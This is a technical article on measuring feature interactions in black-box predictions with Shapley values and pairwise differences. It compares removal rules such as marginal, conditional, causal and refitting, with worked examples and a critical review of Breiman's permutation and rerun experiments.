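# Measuring Feature Interactions in Black-Box Predictions by Shapley Values and by Conditioning

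## What an interaction between features means in one prediction

A feature is a single entry of a model's input, such as a patient's age or a passenger's sex. Two features interact when their joint effect on the model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. When features interact, a list with one score per feature leaves out the part of the output that is due to a combination of features rather than to any one of them alone.

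A linear regression has one coefficient per feature, and these coefficients explain the model. A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has nothing comparable, so a general explanation method treats the model as a black box, changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, note a practical advantage of this approach. The same method works for every type of model, so users can keep it when they replace the model.

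Changing the inputs often means removing some of them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 existing methods that work this way. It sorted them by how each one removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes each feature's influence.

The predictor f is the trained model, the instance x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and N is the full set of features. Features in the known set S keep the instance's values, and a removal rule replaces the values of the others, for example with a neutral value or with values drawn from data. The subset value v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. So v(N) is f(x), and v(∅), where no features are known, is the predictor's average output. A predictor with n features has 2ⁿ subset values for each instance.

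The paper *Faith-Shap* (2022) starts from the same reduction, taking the function v as given and deriving interaction scores from it. The choice of removal rule can change these scores considerably, but it doesn't change how an interaction is defined in terms of v.

### Departure from additivity

A predictor is additive when its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both inputs uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and explain the prediction at x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3. Each input averages zero, so the expected prediction with neither input known, v(∅), is 4. Knowing only x₁ raises it to 5, knowing only x₂ lowers it to 3, and knowing both gives 4. Feature 1 adds 1 whether or not feature 2 is known, and feature 2 subtracts 1 whether or not feature 1 is known.

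The pairwise difference measures how far a pair of features departs from this behaviour:

D_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

In the linear example it is 4 − 5 − 3 + 4 = 0. The same four terms can be regrouped as the effect of learning i when j is already known, minus the effect of learning i when j is not:

D_ij(S) = [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) interprets its interaction scores as the change in feature i's score when feature j is present rather than absent. Swapping i and j gives the same value, so the score describes the pair.

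If knowing either feature alone raises the output, a positive pairwise difference means synergy, where knowing both raises it by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, let f = x₁ AND x₂ with independent fair binary inputs, at the instance (1,1). The subset values are 1/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with one feature known and 1 with both, so D₁₂(∅) = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = +1/4. Under the same condition, a negative difference means redundancy, where each feature supplies part of what the other would have. These labels depend on the direction of the separate effects. Explaining the probability of class 0 instead of class 1 changes every subset value v to 1 − v, which flips the sign of the pairwise difference even though the predictor is the same.

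The interaction between two features can depend on the context S, the set of other features that are known when the difference is taken, so an interaction value should be reported with its context. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, describes a perfect model of a parity problem in which the class is the exclusive-or of three binary attributes, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and a fourth attribute is irrelevant. If the bits are fair and independent, the probability of the correct class is 0.5 until all three relevant attributes are known, when it becomes 1. The pairwise difference of A₁ and A₂ is therefore 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 if A₃ is known, and 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 if nothing else is known.

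*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) also defines interaction without reference to an instance. A function contains an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of subfunctions that each leave out one of those features. The paper's example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. It cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. If removing a feature sets it to zero, the pairwise difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 at the instance (1,1), but 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 at (1,−1). So a zero difference at one instance does not show that the predictor is additive, although a nonzero difference rules additivity out, provided that the removal rule fills in missing features without regard to the known ones.

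### The predictor, the process behind the data, and correlation

The word "interaction" has caused much confusion in the applied literature. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014) discussed it in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to the editor prompted by a review of random forests (models that combine many decision trees). They use the statistical meaning, a departure from an additive regression model that appears as a product term. For a binary outcome, logistic regression models the log-odds as β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂. The effect of x₁ is then β₁ + β₃x₂, which depends on x₂ unless β₃ is zero.

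Their example is whether a hospital assesses fetal health correctly. A good ultrasound device helps only if the staff are trained to use it, so the device and the training interact. Trained staff help a little even without the device, because they can listen to the heartbeat. This interaction is part of the data-generating process, so it exists whether or not anyone trains a model.

Features can be correlated without interacting. Hospitals with high standards tend to have both trained staff and clean floors, so the two features are correlated, but the effect of training does not depend on the state of the floors. If a regression omits training, clean floors will appear to improve diagnosis, and this apparent effect vanishes once training is included. A coefficient that changes when another feature enters the model is a sign of association between the features, though people mistake it for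 interaction. Device and training are both correlated and interacting, which is perhaps why the two ideas are so easy to confuse.

The pairwise difference D_ij(S) describes the predictor f, not the hospitals or the correlation. A predictor can contain interactions that the process lacks, and Boulesteix and colleagues explained in a 2014 letter how this happens in trees. If x₁ and x₂ have purely additive effects and a tree splits first on x₁, x₂ should ideally appear in both branches with the same effect. Random variation in a finite sample makes that extremely rare, and a random forest makes it rarer still because each split chooses from a random subset of the features. In practice, a tree nearly always looks as though it contains interactions, and Boulesteix and colleagues knew of no standard way to identify the genuine ones by inspecting the trees.

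The opposite problem arises when the data contain no evidence about whether two features interact. Suppose every hospital in the sample with a good device also has trained staff. The sample then cannot show whether training modifies the effect of the device. The predictor will still return an output for a good device without trained staff, and a pairwise difference may well use that output, even though it depends on how the learning algorithm behaves where it has no data. Correlation between features can thus distort the measurement of an interaction, although correlation is not itself an interaction. Some removal rules create a second distortion by making v(S) itself depend on the correlation.

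Robnik-Šikonja points out that whether an explanation is correct for a model does not depend on whether the model's prediction is correct. An accurately measured interaction therefore describes how the model behaves, even if the model predicts poorly.

### Dependence on the output scale

Many classifiers add up evidence on the log-odds scale and then convert the total to a probability. Consider a predictor with log-odds −4 + 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are switches, each off (0) or on (1). The instance has both switches on, and removing a feature turns its switch off. On the log-odds scale, the four subset values are −4, −2, −2 and 0, and the pairwise difference is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, so the pairwise difference in probability is 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.02, or about 0.28. If the output is instead a decision that is yes (1) when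 the probability is at least 0.5 and no (0) otherwise, only having both switches on gives a yes, and the pairwise difference is 1.

The sign of the interaction can also change. If the intercept is 0 instead of −4, the log-odds remain additive, but the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the pairwise difference is about −0.28. The curve that converts log-odds to probability is steepest in the middle and flattens at both ends. Two features that each raise the log-odds therefore raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects when the prediction starts in the lower flat part, and by less when it starts in the middle.

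*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds the same dependence in Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders in which features become known. If a model is linear in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value for the log-odds depends on its own value but not on the other features' values. Its Shapley value for the probability or the binary decision also depends on the other features' values and their variance.

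The right scale depends on the purpose. Log-odds suit questions about how the model combines evidence, and probability suits decisions based on the prediction. A statement such as "these features do not interact" is incomplete without a scale, and two analysts may disagree about it only because they used different scales.

### The predictor x₁ OR x₂

Some interactions remain on any scale, and a very small predictor is enough to show one. Let f = x₁ OR x₂, where both inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and explain the prediction at (1,1). Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use this case to show what goes wrong in earlier methods. There are only four subset values:

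| Known set S | Inputs still possible | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 |
| {1} | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 |
| {2} | (0,1), (1,1) | 1 |
| {1, 2} | (1,1) | 1 |

The pairwise difference is D₁₂(∅) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4, which is the negative interaction that Štrumbelj and Kononenko report. Knowing either feature alone raises the expected prediction from 3/4 to 1, so learning the other doesn't change it. If the predictor returned any two numbers a < b in place of 0 and 1, the pairwise difference would be (a − b)/4, which is still negative.

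### Changing one feature at a time

An obvious way to explain a prediction is to remove each feature in turn, keep the others at the instance's values, and record how the prediction changes. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a version of this method in 2008, which later became available in software as EXPLAIN. Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine published another the same year in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*. The two versions differ in detail, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2013 paper gives one formula for both. In terms of subset values, the contribution of feature i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

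EXPLAIN computes it by substitution. For a feature with a few discrete values, it puts each possible value into the instance in turn, asks for a prediction each time, and averages the predictions with weights equal to the values' prior probabilities. For a numerical feature it first cuts the range into intervals and uses their midpoints. The contribution is the original prediction minus this average. (There are also versions that compare log-odds or information gain, so the choice of scale comes up here as well.)

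This works for an additive predictor. In the linear example, it gives the features' exact effects, 4 − 3 = 1 for the first and 4 − 5 = −1 for the second. On the OR predictor, it gives 1 − 1 = 0 for each feature, because the other feature's value of 1 already makes the output 1. Yet together the two features raised the expected prediction from 3/4 to 1.

Each zero is accurate, since hiding only x₁ or only x₂ doesn't change the prediction, but it is a mistake to conclude that both inputs are irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper attributes the problem to "conditionally dependent" feature values, an unfortunate phrase given the confusion that Boulesteix and colleagues describe. The problem comes from the OR, since the two inputs are independent coin flips.

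For two features, the error is exactly the pairwise difference D₁₂(∅). The two contributions sum to 2v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), which equals the total change v({1,2}) − v(∅) plus D₁₂(∅). For OR, the sum is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. For AND, it is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, which is more than the total change of 3/4. The sum equals the total change only when the pairwise difference is zero. This fits the conclusion of *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013) that removing single features is effective as long as the model is additive.

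The method still detects some interactions. On the parity problem, it assigns 0.5 to each of the three relevant attributes and 0 to the irrelevant one, so it identifies the right features, although their contributions sum to 1.5 when the prediction changed by only 0.5. It misses interactions between redundant features, where one can make up for the absence of another.

Redundancy can be detected only by removing features together, and methods differ in how many combinations they test. One family tests chosen features in a single context and leaves the rest as they are. It began with the statistician Leo Breiman's permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a data set and records the rise in the model's error. Because Breiman's measure takes features one at a time, it does not measure interactions. Testing a pair in one context requires the four subset values of the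 pairwise difference. The other family, after Štrumbelj and Kononenko, averages over all contexts, which in principle requires all 2ⁿ subset values. On the parity problem, testing A₁ and A₂ gives 0.5 when A₃ is known and 0 when nothing is known. Averaging over contexts with Shapley weights gives 0.25, which is not the pair's value in any single context.

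## Choosing how to remove a feature from the input

A trained predictor usually needs a value for every feature, so an analyst cannot remove a feature by leaving it blank. There are five common rules for filling in the missing values. In the table, (x_S, z) is an input with the instance's values for the known features S and the values z for the removed ones, and K is the number of random draws.

| Removal rule | Subset value v(S) | Data needed | Cost per subset |
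|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b), where b comes from one chosen reference input | The reference input | 1 prediction |
| Uniform draws | Mean of f(x_S, u), where u is uniform over the removed features' ranges | The range of each feature | K predictions |
| Marginal draws | Mean of f(x_S, z), where z comes from random rows of the data | A sample of inputs | K predictions |
| Conditional draws | Mean of f(x_S, z), where z follows the distribution of the removed features given x_S | A sample of inputs and a model of their dependence | K predictions, plus the work of fitting that model |
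| Refitting | f_S(x_S), where f_S is a new model that learns from the features in S alone | Labelled training data and the learning algorithm | 1 training run and 1 prediction |

Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so explaining one instance takes 1,024 predictions with a fixed baseline, or about 100,000 with 100 random draws per subset. Refitting takes 1,022 new models, since the full model already exists and the average outcome serves as the prediction for the empty set, but the same models can explain every instance. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja used refitting in 2009, and a year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced it with random draws, which need no retraining. Lundberg and Lee (2016) describe retraining on every subset as a brute-force way to compute Shapley values in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*.

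### Baselines and marginal draws

Using a fixed baseline takes little computation, but it makes the result depend on a single reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the mean of the data and, for images, a blurred copy among the common choices. For example, for the predictor x₁ OR x₂ at the instance (1,1), the baseline (0,0) gives subset values of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the pairwise difference is −1. Each of the other three possible baselines already makes the output 1, so all four subset values are 1 and the difference is 0.

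The average over the four baselines is −1/4, the same value that independent fair inputs gave earlier. Drawing feature values uniformly is always equivalent to averaging over every point in the input space as a baseline, with equal weights. This requires only the features' ranges, but if the range for income extends to ten million, that income counts as much as an ordinary one.

Marginal draws use the rows of a data set as baselines, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. An additive predictor has a pairwise difference of zero for every baseline, so the average over rows is also zero. If the analyst uses the same rows for all four subset values, sampling noise cannot produce an interaction that the predictor lacks.

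### Estimating conditional draws

Conditional draws are harder because the values of the removed features must fit the known ones. They could be taken from rows that match the instance on every known feature, but with continuous features there may be no such rows. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared methods for dealing with this problem in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. Some generate draws and average the resulting predictions, while others use regression to estimate the average directly.

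The simplest generator assumes that the features follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. If R is the set of removed features, μ the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix, the removed features are then also normal given the known ones, with

mean μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S) and covariance Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR.

For two standard normal features with correlation 0.8, the removed feature has a conditional mean of 0.8 times the known value and a conditional variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) also uses a Gaussian copula for features that are individually far from normal. This method converts each feature to a normal scale, draws samples with the same formulas, and converts them back.

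The empirical method of Aas and colleagues makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives each training row a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the row's distance from the instance on the known features, adjusted for their scales and correlations. The subset value is the weighted average of the predictions when these rows supply the removed features. If the bandwidth σ is small, the average depends on a few close rows and is noisy. As σ increases, the weights become more similar and the result approaches that of marginal removal. Close rows also become scarce as the number of known features grows, so Aas and colleagues tried using the empirical method for up to three known features and the Gaussian method for more.

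They tested these estimators in a simulation with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a boosted tree model, where they could closely approximate the true conditional Shapley values. The mean absolute error was 1.182 for marginal draws, 0.377 for the Gaussian method, 0.307 for the empirical method and 0.199 for the combination of the empirical and Gaussian methods. Tree SHAP, a fast method for tree models, had an error of 1.181, although its developers had expected it to account for some dependence.

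Generative methods train a separate model to produce values for the removed features. Regression methods train a model to predict f(x) from the features in S, because the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional expectation. They use either one model per subset or a single model that receives a mask value for each missing feature. This resembles refitting, but the target is the predictor's output rather than the recorded outcome, so the result still describes f.

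Olsen and colleagues recommend a parametric method, such as the Gaussian one, when the analyst can specify the distribution almost correctly. Otherwise they recommend a generative method or a regression model similar in form to the predictor. Regression is often slow to train but then explains each prediction quickly, while methods that draw random samples are usually faster to train but slower to explain each prediction. The choice therefore also depends on how many predictions need explaining.

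Many users never choose a removal rule because their software sets one by default. SHAP, the most widely used package for Shapley values, includes Kernel SHAP, which works with any predictor, and Tree SHAP. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes marginal draws as the default in Kernel SHAP, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports the same default for recent releases of Tree SHAP. Tree SHAP also has a path-dependent mode, which uses the tree's structure instead of a separate sample. The R package shapr, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, offers a broad range of conditional estimators. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction may therefore have used different removal rules.

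### Two examples with correlated features

Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal features with correlation 0.8, and let the instance be (1,1). If we remove one feature, its mean is 0 under marginal removal, regardless of the other feature's value, and 0.8 under conditional removal, because the other feature is 1. Two features can be added in only two orders, so the Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1,2}) − v({2}).

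| Predictor and rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley values | D₁₂(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂, marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂, conditional | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 and 1 | −1.6 |
| x₁, marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| x₁, conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.8 |

For x₁ + x₂, both removal rules give the same Shapley values in this example. Under conditional removal, each feature contributes 1.8 if it becomes known first and 0.2 if it becomes known second, and the average is again 1. The pairwise difference instead subtracts the first contribution from the second, which gives 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6. This example contradicts Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two rules give different Shapley values whenever features are dependent. The agreement depends on the instance, though. At (1,0), marginal removal gives Shapley values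 of 1 and 0, while conditional removal gives 1.4 and −0.4.

The second predictor ignores x₂. Conditional removal still gives x₂ a Shapley value of 0.4, because knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.8. It also gives the pair a difference of −0.8, although a function of one variable cannot contain an interaction.

For any linear predictor ax₁ + bx₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the conditional pairwise difference is −ρ(bx₁ + ax₂), which is zero everywhere when the features are uncorrelated. For x₁ + x₂ with correlation 0.8, it is −1.6 at (1,1), +1.6 at (−1,−1) and 0 at (1,−1). An analyst who read these values as interactions would find a negative interaction at the first point, a positive one at the second and none at the third, even though the predictor only adds the two features.

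Conditional removal can also hide a real interaction. For f = x₁x₂ + x₁/4, with the same features and instance, the conditional subset values are 0.8 with nothing known, 1.05 with x₁ known, 1 with x₂ known and 1.25 with both known. The pairwise difference is 1.25 − 1.05 − 1 + 0.8 = 0, because the product term contributes 0.2 and the linear term contributes −0.2. A conditional pairwise difference therefore mixes dependence in the data with interaction in the predictor, and the two contributions cannot be separated from the difference alone.

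The result of marginal removal still depends partly on the correlation. Marginal removal ignores the link between known and removed features but keeps the links among the removed ones, because their values are drawn together from the same row. For f = x₁x₂ at (1,1), the marginal subset values are 0.8, 0, 0 and 1, so the pairwise difference is 1.8, whereas it would be 1 with uncorrelated features. Changing the size of an interaction that the predictor has is a milder problem than reporting one that it lacks.

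### The dispute between marginal and conditional removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal removal in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. Observing that a patient is tall changes the weight one should expect, but typing a larger height into a program does not change the weight already typed in. Janzing and colleagues treat the program's inputs as the causes of its output, and an explanation as a description of what happens when someone sets those inputs. In the notation of causal inference, setting the inputs in S is the intervention do(X_S = x_S). The expected output is then the mean of f(x_S, Z), where Z follows the removed features' ordinary joint distribution. This is marginal removal, and it requires no knowledge of how height and weight affect each other in the world.

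Their main example is a predictor f = x₁ with two binary features that always match. Conditional removal gives the unused feature x₂ a Shapley value of x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both features are 1. This is consistent with the Shapley property that a feature with no effect receives zero, because the property concerns effects on the subset value v, and under conditional removal v({2}) differs from v(∅) even though f never reads x₂. Giving unused features nonzero values is still a serious defect for someone auditing a lending model for use of a protected attribute.

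Aas and colleagues start from the idea that a subset's value should reflect all the information in the known features. If two features are correlated, knowing one gives some information about the other, and the conditional expectation uses it. This expectation is the best guess at f(x) from the known features, as measured by squared error. Kernel SHAP approximates it with marginal draws by assuming that features are independent. Aas and colleagues argue that this approximation can give very wrong answers when features are dependent.

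One example is a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, a group of related features raised the predicted probability of default more than any other group under conditional removal, but lowered it the most under marginal removal. A bank explaining its decision to this customer would give opposite reasons depending on which removal method its software used.

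Both groups of researchers also ran simulations, but these cannot settle the dispute because each group tested how well estimators approximate the quantity it had already chosen. Janzing and colleagues used linear predictors, with up to ten simulated features and with smartphone sensor data, and compared each feature's Shapley value with its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal removal came closer to this benchmark, which is exactly what marginal removal gives in theory for a linear predictor. Aas and colleagues measured errors against the true conditional Shapley values.

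A more common argument for conditional removal is that marginal draws create inputs that never occur in real data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Suppose two binary features, x₁ and x₂, always match, and the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) each occur half the time. The predictors x₁, x₁ AND x₂, and x₁ OR x₂ then give the same output on every input that occurs.

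| Predictor | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Marginal D₁₂(∅) at (1,1) | Conditional D₁₂(∅) at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Marginal removal distinguishes the three predictors, but only by using their outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), inputs that never occur. Conditional removal doesn't use those outputs, so it cannot distinguish a predictor with no interaction from one with synergy. No method could do so without those outputs, because the three functions are identical at all other inputs.

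Gnasso concludes that the two rules estimate different quantities and that neither is better in general. That seems right for Shapley values, because the credit that conditional removal gives to an unused feature reflects the information that feature carries about the prediction. For interactions, marginal removal has an advantage, because only it guarantees a value of zero for every additive predictor.

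### Extrapolation to inputs that do not occur

The guarantee is less useful if the predictor behaves erratically where it had no training data. Hooker and Mentch used simulations to measure how much this matters for permutation importance, not Shapley values (a later version, with Zhou, appeared in 2021 as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*). Their results are also relevant to marginal removal, because shuffling a feature produces the same kinds of implausible input as drawing it from the data without regard to the known values.

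The simulated outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 observations, and ranked the features by importance. They report averages over 50 simulations, although the caption to the results gives 10 models.

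When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly because a linear model extends the same straight-line relationship into regions without data.

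More data helped only partly. In other simulations, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. These two features then had the same coefficient as a third, so all three should have had an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. With weak correlation, the excess importance of x₁ and x₂ disappeared in larger samples. With strong correlation, it shrank, but their average rank never fell below 5.

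A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, x₂ had no effect, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9. A random forest was trained on 200 such points. Its predictions did not depend on x₂ where the data lay, along the diagonal of the unit square, but they depended on both features in the two empty corners. A tree has no training points in an empty corner, so its prediction there is an average over points from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where the tree split. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into these corners and makes this irrelevant feature appear important.

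The forest depends on x₂ in the corners, so marginal removal describes it correctly. But it would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ matters for the outcome, or for predictions on ordinary inputs. Whether the corners deserve attention depends on how people will use the predictor. They should matter to a developer who worries about unusual or manipulated inputs, but a doctor explaining a routine prediction has little reason to consider them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026), however, treats all methods based on unrestricted shuffling as flawed and proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

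### Causal rules and restrictions to plausible inputs

Some researchers seek a compromise by using the causal relations among the features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines the subset value as the expected outcome when someone intervenes in the world to set the features in S to the instance's values, so that other features change if the altered ones affect them. Janzing and colleagues also use the do-operator, but their intervention changes only the program's inputs. Witter and colleagues explain an outcome in a causal model, but the same rule can explain a predictor if f(X) replaces the outcome.

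Causal removal treats the two correlated normal features differently depending on why they are correlated. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 raises the mean of x₂ to 0.8, but setting x₂ to 1 leaves the mean of x₁ at 0. For f = x₁ + x₂, the subset values are then 0, 1.8, 1 and 2, and the pairwise difference is −0.8, so an additive predictor can still have a nonzero pairwise difference. If the features are correlated because they share a common cause, setting one does not change the other, and the result is the same as under marginal removal. For f = x₁, with x₁ causing x₂, the unused feature x₂ now receives zero. Causal removal therefore gives a cause credit for what it contributes through its effect, but gives the effect no credit for what its cause contributes.

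It also requires a causal model, which the data alone seldom determine. A known causal graph can reduce the number of values to compute. If x₁ affects the outcome only through x₃, then setting both features gives the same value as setting x₃ alone. Witter and colleagues found that the number of distinct values for n features ranges from n to 2ⁿ, depending on the graph. They also proved that the data and the graph determine the effect of setting any subset of features if they determine the effect of setting each feature alone.

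Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid needing a known graph by learning one from the data with statistical tests of independence. The method draws a removed feature's value from its marginal distribution if the feature has no causes in the graph, and otherwise from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of its causes. It then multiplies each feature's score by the feature's estimated causal effect on the outcome and rescales the scores to the correct total. This reweighting makes the scores harder to interpret, because they combine the predictor's behaviour with estimates of causal effects in the world. An analyst can compute a pairwise difference from the subset values before the reweighting.

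Another compromise, RelShap, keeps marginal draws but excludes impossible combinations. Lee and colleagues describe a 35-year-old loan applicant in a table that also records life stage as young, middle or older. Kernel SHAP fills in the life stage from other applicants, and so evaluates the model on a 35-year-old who is "older". RelShap finds the rule in the database that age determines life stage, and replaces "older" with "middle" whenever age is known. In this example, the score for life stage fell from 0.23 to 0, and age became the top-ranked feature.

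Such hard rules are easier to verify than an estimated distribution, but they do not separate dependence between features from interaction in the predictor. If age determines life stage, then adding life stage to a set that already contains age changes nothing, so v(S ∪ {age, life stage}) = v(S ∪ {age}). The pairwise difference reduces to v(S) − v(S ∪ {life stage}), the negative of the effect of adding life stage to S. It is nonzero whenever that effect is nonzero, even if the predictor is additive. Restricting draws to plausible inputs therefore has part of the same problem as conditional removal, because every such restriction makes the removed features depend on the known ones.

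### Matching the rule to the question

Marginal removal is the natural choice for testing whether the predictor combines two features. A fixed baseline is also a natural choice when a feature has an obvious reference value, such as "off" for a switch. The analyst should check how many of the filled-in inputs lie far from the data. If the result depends mainly on those inputs, it describes how the predictor extrapolates, and a claim about ordinary inputs needs other evidence.

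Conditional removal is appropriate for measuring how much the known values reveal about the prediction, as when someone has only part of a record and wants to know what the model would probably return. A nonzero pairwise difference then means that one feature changes how informative the other is, but it is not evidence that the predictor is non-additive. Causal removal suits questions about changing a feature in the world, such as how a patient's predicted risk would change if the patient stopped smoking, provided that the causal model is credible.

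Refitting is useful for deciding which features to collect for the next model, because it shows how well the learning algorithm does without them. It can give the same result as conditional removal if the original predictor returns the true average outcome for every input and each new model does the same for its own subset of features. Real models trained on limited data will miss these averages by varying amounts, so differences between training runs will also affect the pairwise difference.

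Refitting has a more basic weakness when the predictor is already in use, because v(N) is the only subset value that comes from that predictor. Suppose the outcome is exactly x₁ and the features again have a correlation of 0.8. At the instance (1,1), a model refitted on x₁ alone returns 1, and a model refitted on x₂ alone returns 0.8. If the predictor in use is f = x₁, the Shapley values are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. If it is f = x₂, v(N) is still 1, so the Shapley values are the same. The larger score then goes to x₁, which this predictor does not use, because the explanation describes what the learning algorithm would do with the data.

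## Conditioning on selected features by permutation and refitting

An analyst who suspects that particular features interact can test them without computing all 2ⁿ subset values. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) shuffled the values of chosen variables and retrained the model on only a few of them to understand "the interaction of variables that is providing the predictive accuracy". Both methods measure changes in error, however, and isolating an interaction takes several such measurements.

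### Breiman's shuffling and reruns

A random forest trains each tree on cases drawn with replacement from the training data. The draw misses about a third of the cases, and these out-of-bag cases serve as test data for that tree. Breiman measured the importance of a variable as follows:

1. Grow a tree and collect its out-of-bag cases.
2. Shuffle the variable's values among those cases, leaving all other values alone.
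3. Send the altered cases down the tree and save the class that each one receives.
4. After the last tree, give each case the class with the most votes among the trees for which it was out of bag.
5. Compare these classes with the true ones, and report the percentage increase in error over the rate with nothing shuffled.

His first example was a diabetes data set with 768 cases, eight variables and two classes. In a forest of 1,000 trees, shuffling variable 2 raised the error by far the most, followed by variables 8 and 6. He then reran the forest on selected variables and measured the error on held-out cases.

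| Variables in the rerun | Test error |
|---|---|
| All eight | 23.1% |
| 2 | 29.7% |
| 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| 2 and 6 | 26.4% |

Variable 8 had ranked second in importance, but adding it to variable 2 lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding variable 6 lowered it by 3.3 points. The text then explains why variable 6 "seems important, yet is no help once variable 2 is entered", which contradicts these figures. The same paragraph notes that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so "variable 6" is almost certainly a slip for variable 8.

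The explanation itself is sound. Suppose two variables are identical and both predict the outcome. The trees will use each about equally often, so shuffling either one makes the forest less accurate, because the trees stay the same and still split on it. But refitting the forest with only one of them loses no accuracy, because the new trees can use the one that remains.

In Breiman's other example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error. A forest that used only these votes had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16 issues.

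### What the reruns leave out

It is tempting to interpret the 3.3-point gain from variable 6 as an interaction with variable 2, and the 0.3-point gain from variable 8 as the lack of one. Neither conclusion follows. Let e(S) be the test error of a forest trained on the variables in S, with e(∅) the error of always guessing the more common class. The interaction between variables 2 and 6, measured in error reduction, is

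[e({2}) − e({2, 6})] − [e(∅) − e({6})].

The first bracket is the 3.3 points. The second is how much variable 6 reduces the error without variable 2, and Breiman reports neither of its terms. Suppose guessing gives an error of 35%. If variable 6 alone gives 33%, it reduces the error by 2 points on its own and by 3.3 points after variable 2, so the two are synergistic by 1.3 points. If variable 6 alone gives 31.7%, the two don't interact. If it gives 30%, they are redundant by 1.7 points. Similarly, variable 8 could be redundant with variable 2 or just a weak predictor.

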